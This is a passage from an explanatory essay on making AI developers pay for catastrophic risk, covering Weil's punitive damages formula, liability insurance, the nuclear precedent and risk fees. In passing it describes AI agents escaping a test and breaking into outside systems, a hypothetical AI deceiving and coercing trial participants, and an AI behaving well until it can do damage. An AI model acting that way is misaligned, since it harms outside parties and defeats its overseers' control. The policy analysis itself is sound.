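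The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would provide broader protection, covering contractors and former employees as well as current staff. It would protect reports that a developer had failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger, even if the developer had broken no law, and would give people who lost their jobs double their back pay. The bill does not appear to have passed, and it too will lapse on 3 January. A former xAI engineer who now leads an AI safety think tank has sued the company, alleging that it fired him for raising safety concerns, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026).

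### Does disclosure make companies safer?

There is some evidence that disclosure law can reduce risks before they materialise. Since 2010, American mining companies that file reports with the SEC have had to include their safety records, although these were already available on a government website. In a 2017 study, Hans Christensen and colleagues compared these companies' mines with those of companies that do not file such reports. They found that the requirement reduced injuries by 13% and safety citations by 11%, but also slightly lowered productivity. Putting public records where investors and directors would see them was apparently enough to change how the mines operated.

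Another famous success of disclosure law, restaurant hygiene grading, looks doubtful. Los Angeles County began making restaurants display hygiene grades in their windows in 1998, and a 2003 study credited the grades with cutting hospital admissions for food poisoning by about 20%. Daniel Ho and colleagues re-examined the data in 2019 and found that the apparent improvement came from the end of a salmonella outbreak across southern California.

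Anthropic's filing gives a long list of things that might go wrong, but unlike a mine's safety record, it gives an investor no way to tell whether Anthropic is safer than OpenAI, or safer than it was last year. Mills puts the risk section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's offering document. Jay Ritter, a finance professor quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, says companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks. They have good reason to, because an extra warning is easy to add and may defeat a lawsuit.

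The warnings do not seem to have raised Anthropic's cost of capital, either. AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) notes that the price was above the expected range, and the shares rose 17% on the first day. Investors may have already known about the dangers or thought the profits justified them. In both cases, the market gave the company no financial reason to be more careful.

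The SEC or Congress could require each AI developer to report how many times its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems, how long staff took to notice, and how many tests they stopped as a result. A short table of these numbers would probably be more useful than another 50 pages of warnings. But each developer would be counting its own incidents, so the one with the worst monitoring might report the fewest. A mining company cannot improve its record by looking less carefully, because government inspectors issue the citations it reports.

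## Can damages for small accidents deter catastrophes?

Counting escaped agents would help investors compare developers, but it would not make a developer pay for the danger it creates. Tort law, which lets people sue over injuries, can make a developer pay for the harm it causes, but only up to what it owns. A large enough catastrophe could therefore leave any developer judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the full damages.

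Suppose a developer worth $500 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $50 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $50 billion a year. The developer can lose at most $500 billion, so its expected loss is at most $500 million a year, or 1% of the expected harm. A safeguard that cost $1 billion a year and halved the risk would reduce the expected harm by $25 billion a year but the developer's expected loss by at most $250 million, so a developer that cared only about money would not buy it. It would also have no financial reason to reduce the damage from $50 trillion to $5 trillion, since either amount would bankrupt it.

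Harm on this scale is conceivable. *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* (Friedman, 2025) cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion and notes that someone might use AI to release a more destructive virus.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, doubts that the main problem is AI companies being judgment-proof, or unable to pay the damages they owe. By Trout's assessment, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily survive a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover, but many start-ups could not. Trout considered Anthropic a doubtful case when it was valued at about $60 billion, but it is now worth $1.5 trillion and could probably pay. Trout thinks the race for market share and overconfidence matter more than ability to pay, and that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would not behave much differently if their companies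 had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents.

Insurers can pay $20 billion, but a catastrophe could cost far more. Even a company worth $1.5 trillion could pay only 3% of a $50 trillion loss.

### Charging for the catastrophe that did not happen

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, wants AI developers to pay for uninsurable risks before they cause harm. He uses the term for risks of harm so large that no court could collect compensation for it. When an AI system causes a smaller accident in a way that shows it could have been far worse, the jury would add punitive damages for the uninsurable risk the developer took.

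Weil's standard example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a dangerous drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and some become seriously ill. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024), 100 participants suffer $100,000 of harm each. The jury finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. Divided among the participants, that would give each $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000 for their own harm.

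The general formula comes from Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

- S is the punitive damages that one plaintiff receives.
- N is the expected uninsurable harm from the developer's conduct.
- CP is the plaintiff's ordinary compensation.
- CT is the total expected harm for which courts could make the developer pay compensation.
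- EP is the elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury. It measures how much precautions against that injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe.
- EA is the average of this elasticity across all the injuries that courts could compensate.

If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected injury also halve the uninsurable risk, the elasticity is 1. If they reduce the uninsurable risk by only 10%, the elasticity is 0.2, because 10% is a fifth of 50%. Plaintiffs therefore receive more under the formula when their injuries have the same cause as the possible catastrophe.

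### An example from start to finish

Every injury in Weil's trial has the same cause, so the elasticities cancel out. To see their effect, suppose instead that the system deceived 75 of the participants, while the other 25 received the wrong dose because of an ordinary software error. Each still suffers $100,000 of harm.

The jury first estimates N. Weil suggests that experts test the system to estimate the probability that it could cause a particular catastrophe, and the probability that it would if it could. Suppose they put the first at 10% and the second at 2%. Multiplying them gives 0.2%, and 0.2% of $1 trillion in harm is $2 billion. A real calculation would add up several such scenarios, and the total would still be a minimum because the experts would miss some. The calculation should use only what the developer knew or should have known when it released the system, not what the accident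 later revealed.

Each participant's compensation is $100,000, one hundredth of the $10 million total. If preventing deception would reduce the uninsurable risk in proportion, the elasticity for the 75 participants is 1. If fixing the dosing error would reduce it much less, the elasticity for the other 25 might be 0.2. The average across all 100 participants is 0.8.

| Cause of injury | Participants | Calculation | Punitive damages each | Total |
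|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 75 | $2 billion × 1/100 × 1/0.8 | $25 million | $1.875 billion |
| Wrong dose | 25 | $2 billion × 1/100 × 0.2/0.8 | $5 million | $125 million |

The two totals add up to $2 billion, the expected harm from the catastrophe. A patient with a $100,000 injury would get a windfall of up to $25 million, but the law could take part of it. Oregon already takes a share of punitive damages.

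The example so far assumes that the trial was certain to hurt people. If the chance was only 1 in 10, a developer facing a $2 billion award would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. Weil's definition of CT corrects this because it uses expected harm, which would be $1 million for the trial instead of $10 million, making every award ten times larger. But he also writes that estimating CT means working out how much harm the system has actually done, and using that figure would bring back the shortfall. A statute would need to use expected harm, even though it would mean awarding some patients $250 million.

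### Which safety measures would pay off?

A developer deciding what to spend on safety would compare the cost of each measure with the damages it would avoid. The next table uses the same trial and again assumes that all 100 injuries would occur without precautions.

| Measure | Expected harm prevented | Saving if the developer pays only compensation | Saving under Weil's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
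| Check doses, preventing 25 injuries | $2.5 million | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Restrict the system's network access, halving the catastrophe risk but preventing no injuries | $1 billion | Nothing | $1 billion |
| Prevent all 100 injuries without reducing the catastrophe risk | $10 million | $10 million | $2.01 billion |

The second row shows the proposal's main attraction. A developer that pays only compensation gains nothing by making a catastrophe less likely, but under the formula it would be willing to spend up to $1 billion on the network restriction. In the first row, preventing some of the injuries does not reduce the punitive damages, because the remaining plaintiffs divide the same $2 billion.

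The third row shows a serious weakness in relying on damages for small accidents. Nobody can sue without an injury, so a developer would save the most money by preventing every small accident and leaving the larger danger in place.

### Liability without carelessness

Weil's proposal needs two changes to American law. The easier one is to extend strict liability, which is liability without proof of carelessness. Courts already apply it to abnormally dangerous activities. *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, whose owner must pay for a bite however careful they were. Weil would also apply strict liability to the creation of powerful AI systems that nobody fully understands.

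In a negligence case over a road accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk or a smaller car would have been enough. A court would be similarly reluctant to ask whether a developer should have trained a model at all. The plaintiff has to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, which is difficult when researchers do not know how to make such models safe. Product liability claims over a dangerous design face much the same problem, because they usually depend on whether a reasonable alternative existed. Product liability also requires a commercial sale, so it would not cover an internal test.

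Strict liability would matter less in a case like the Hugging Face break-in, since isolating a test network is a well-known precaution. It would matter more if a developer had taken every known precaution and its agents escaped anyway. In either case, the developer would be liable only if somebody were injured.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil called this a modest step for judges but did not expect them to take it soon. Others question whether it would help. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026), Geistfeld warns that strict liability could leave the people it protects worse off if it raises their insurance costs by more than the extra safety is worth. That is a good reason for caution about strict liability for everyday AI injuries, but a weaker one for catastrophes, which hardly anyone can insure against.

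### Limits on punitive damages

The second change is much harder. Courts usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. California requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and a company is liable for punitive damages only if an officer, director or managing agent was involved. The on-call staff who let OpenAI's test continue on 27 June probably would not count as any of these. Weil would drop the malice or recklessness requirement where ordinary damages deter too little, but he told AXRP that judges were unlikely to agree and that legislatures were more likely to.

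A state legislature cannot remove the constitutional limits, however, which come from the due process guarantee and its ban on arbitrary punishment. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003). Curtis Campbell had caused a fatal crash, and his insurer, State Farm, refused to settle with the victims for the $50,000 his policy covered. State Farm assured him that his assets were safe. It then lost at trial and at first refused to pay the part of the judgment above $50,000. Campbell and his wife sued State Farm and won $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages.

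The justices struck down the punitive award by six votes to three. They declined to set a fixed maximum but said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. When the compensation is substantial, punitive damages may be limited to the same amount. Weil's award is 200 times the compensation. At nine times the compensation, the punitive damages in the trial example would be $90 million, or 4.5% of the expected harm.

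The reasoning in *State Farm* damages Weil's proposal as much as the ratio does. Utah's courts had defended the award partly because State Farm would face punishment in only one case in 50,000. Economists consider this a good reason for a larger award, since a company that usually escapes punishment needs a bigger penalty to deter it. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the low odds of punishment had little to do with the harm the Campbells had suffered. The justices also compare punitive damages with the civil penalties for similar conduct, so SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation would count against a $2 billion award.

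A second decision, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), concerned a smoker who died of lung cancer. An Oregon jury awarded his widow $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages after her lawyer asked jurors to think about all the other smokers in the state. The justices held, five to four, that a jury may not punish a defendant for injuring people outside the case. They added that the only potential harm a court may consider is harm to the plaintiff. In a lawsuit over a small AI accident, nearly all the harm from a potential catastrophe would fall on people other than the plaintiff.

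Neither decision completely rules out punitive damages far above the actual harm. A jury may still consider the risk to the public when it judges how blameworthy the defendant was. Oregon's courts later upheld the $79.5 million award on other grounds, and the Supreme Court let it stand. In 1993 the Court had upheld an award 526 times the actual damages, largely because the defendant's scheme could have cost the plaintiff far more.

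Weil replies that a statute would give developers fair notice of what they might owe. He could add that a trial about the risk would let the developer contest every estimate, whereas Philip Morris had no chance to answer the claims of absent smokers. But even with notice, the potential victims would be strangers to the case, and a private award of $2 billion on $10 million of injuries would probably fail. A legislature might do better to call the charge a civil penalty and have it paid to the state. These two decisions would then matter less, though the constitutional ban on excessive fines would still apply.

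### Can a jury price a catastrophe?

Even if the law allowed these damages, a jury would have to estimate N. Weil admits that this is difficult but gives two replies. First, regulators also have to estimate the risk, at least implicitly, when they decide how strict a rule should be, and they do so before an accident has shown how the system fails. Second, juries can make large mistakes without weakening the incentive, because a developer deciding whether to take a risk considers the average award it expects. Awards that are too high in some cases and too low in others can cancel out.

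The second reply works only if the mistakes cancel out. Jurors who have just heard from injured patients may exaggerate the danger, and a wealthy developer can hire better experts to play it down. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that such awards would tell developers clearly what to fix, and suggests that developers might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research. Statutory ranges for different kinds of dangerous behaviour would make awards more predictable but somewhat less accurate.

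### Hidden warnings and missing warnings

As the third row of the earlier table showed, a developer could avoid paying damages by eliminating small accidents. Weil acknowledges this danger and partly addresses it with the elasticities, which direct the money towards injuries that share a cause with the catastrophe. But the elasticities change only how plaintiffs divide the total, so a developer that prevents every small injury still pays nothing.

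Preventing only minor failures would be harder than it sounds, because a developer would have to anticipate every one of them without learning anything that made a major failure less likely. Paying victims to stay quiet would also become expensive, since each could demand close to the expected award. Hugging Face might have sued OpenAI if it could have expected damages of many times its clean-up costs.

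A catastrophe might also come without any accident beforehand. An AI system that understood its situation could behave well until it was able to do serious damage. Weil points out that the accidents need not happen, because developers would take care if they thought accidents were likely. But accidents must be much more likely than catastrophes. He calculates that with 1,000 smaller accidents for every catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest amount a company could pay, but only up to ten times that amount if there are ten accidents for every catastrophe.

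The developer at the start of this section was worth $500 billion and risked $50 trillion of harm, so damages could cover that risk only if there were at least 100 smaller accidents for each catastrophe. With only ten, each award would have to be $5 trillion, and the developer would be judgment-proof again. Nobody knows how many smaller accidents to expect per catastrophe, and Weil accepts that if they turn out to be rare, governments may have to approve models before release, as they do with medicines.

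Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, adds that developers could limit their liability by moving to countries with weaker rules, and that damages do little to influence governments, which matters if a government takes over the leading AI companies.

### Insurance that grows with the danger

A developer that thinks catastrophe is impossible will not expect to pay for one, so Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance, with more cover for models with more dangerous abilities. A developer could not release a model unless it persuaded an insurer to sell it a policy or investors to put up the money. Release would therefore require someone who could lose money, and who would get no credit for the model, to believe that it was safe.

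The amount of available cover limits what this can achieve. Weil told AXRP that policies tend to stop at around $10 billion, and Trout estimates that a company could get at most $20 billion by combining several policies. If the chance of a full payout is 1 in 1,000 each year, the expected payout on $20 billion of cover is $20 million a year. Even a premium five times that size, $100 million, would not deter a developer from using the training method in the earlier example, which earns $300 million a year. Insurers would have to reduce the risk mainly through inspections and conditions, such as refusing cover until the developer isolates its test network.

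Ordinary insurers often do little of this because they compete for customers, and a rival can copy any safety research they pay for. Trout therefore recommends a narrow requirement that developers insure against catastrophes, preferably through one specialised insurer that they own together. Insuring through a developer's own subsidiary would not count.

Friedman's plan would have a similar effect without insurers. If a catastrophe cost more than the responsible developer could pay, its competitors would have to cover the rest, with riskier companies paying larger shares. Five developers worth $500 billion each could pay at most $2.5 trillion, or 5% of a $50 trillion loss, so most victims would still go uncompensated. The better argument for the plan is that each company would have a reason to watch the other four, and competitors understand frontier models better than most insurers do.

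### The nuclear precedent

American nuclear power already combines compulsory insurance with shared liability. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 helped create the industry by limiting what a reactor operator would owe after an accident. Each large plant must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country must contribute, up to about $158 million per reactor before a small surcharge. With roughly 95 reactors, these contributions would add about $15 billion. Beyond that, the operators owe nothing, and Congress decides what to do for the victims. In 2024 Congress extended the scheme to 2065.

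*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes that AI developers alone be liable for the most serious incidents, without proof of carelessness. Their liability would be capped, and they would have to carry insurance. Trout's evidence that insurance can improve safety comes from how the nuclear industry supervises itself. Nuclear insurers send engineers to inspect plants, and operators must join an industry body to get some kinds of cover. That body once took the exceptional step of telling a utility's board and the federal regulator about warnings the utility had ignored, and the utility's top two executives lost their jobs.

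Weil objects that the cap, though sensible if the aim is to compensate victims reliably, leaves the public to bear the worst risks, the ones developers most need a reason to avoid. He also thinks regulators know how to make a reactor safe but not a very capable AI system.

He is right about a cap at the nuclear level, which would reduce the most that Anthropic could lose from about $1.5 trillion to about $15 billion. Trout has a much higher cap in mind and doubts that liability far above $200 billion would make developers more careful, but that cap would also benefit the largest companies. The inspections are worth copying without a cap.

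### The state as insurer of last resort

No private insurer can cover human extinction, so Trout proposes that the government charge developers for that risk instead. A developer would pay a fee for each training run above a certain size, measured in computing power and adjusted for improvements in efficiency. The fee would depend on the estimated risk and would be due even if nobody had been injured. For the risky training method in the earlier example, a full fee would be $1 billion, more than three times the profit the method adds.

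The government would estimate how bad each disaster would be and survey experts, including the developers, about how likely it was. To encourage honesty, it would use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which participants also predict each other's answers and earn more for answers that turn out to be more common than predicted. Developers have a reason to understate the danger, so independent experts would have to make up most of the panel, and the government could ignore a developer's own answer when setting its fee. The revenue would help fund safety research, with the largest subsidies going to projects that many developers supported.

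A fee like this is a tax, since a government could not pay out after an extinction either. It avoids the constitutional problems with punitive damages and does not require a warning accident to happen first. But the fee depends on the odds of a disaster, which are disputed, and a low enough estimate would make the dangerous method profitable again. Weil objects to taxing AI because nobody can yet tell before release how dangerous a particular system is, so a tax might treat careful and careless developers alike. The nuclear scheme had this defect because its government indemnity fees depended only on a plant's power output.

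The two approaches could work together. A modest fee on every large training run would cover dangers that arise without warning, and higher penalties after a near miss would make careless developers pay more.

### What legislators and insurers have done

Three recent legislative measures deal with ordinary injuries, and none would make a developer pay damages for a catastrophe that did not happen. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. That would help a victim of escaped agents, who would still have to prove negligence or another wrong. A Rhode Island bill introduced in 2025 came closer to Weil's ideas, proposing strict liability for some injuries to people who were not using the AI system. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in Congress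 the same year, would instead shield developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their products, if the developers publish enough technical information.

Many existing insurance policies neither mention nor exclude AI, so insurers may be covering AI accidents without charging for them. They have begun to withdraw this coverage. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for several kinds of policy, including those that protect company directors. Insurers paid for Meta's $190 million privacy settlement, but under an exclusion like Berkley's, directors in a similar case about AI might have to pay more themselves. That would make them more careful but leave less money to recover.

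*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies using AI agents could buy billions of dollars of insurance that explicitly covers AI by 2030 if insurers shared data on incidents and agreed on safety standards. But three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, so one faulty model could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude such losses for now, and expect catastrophic risks to need other arrangements, such as an insurer owned by the developers or a government guarantee. Without one of these, developers could not comply with a law requiring them to insure against catastrophe, because nobody would sell them the cover.
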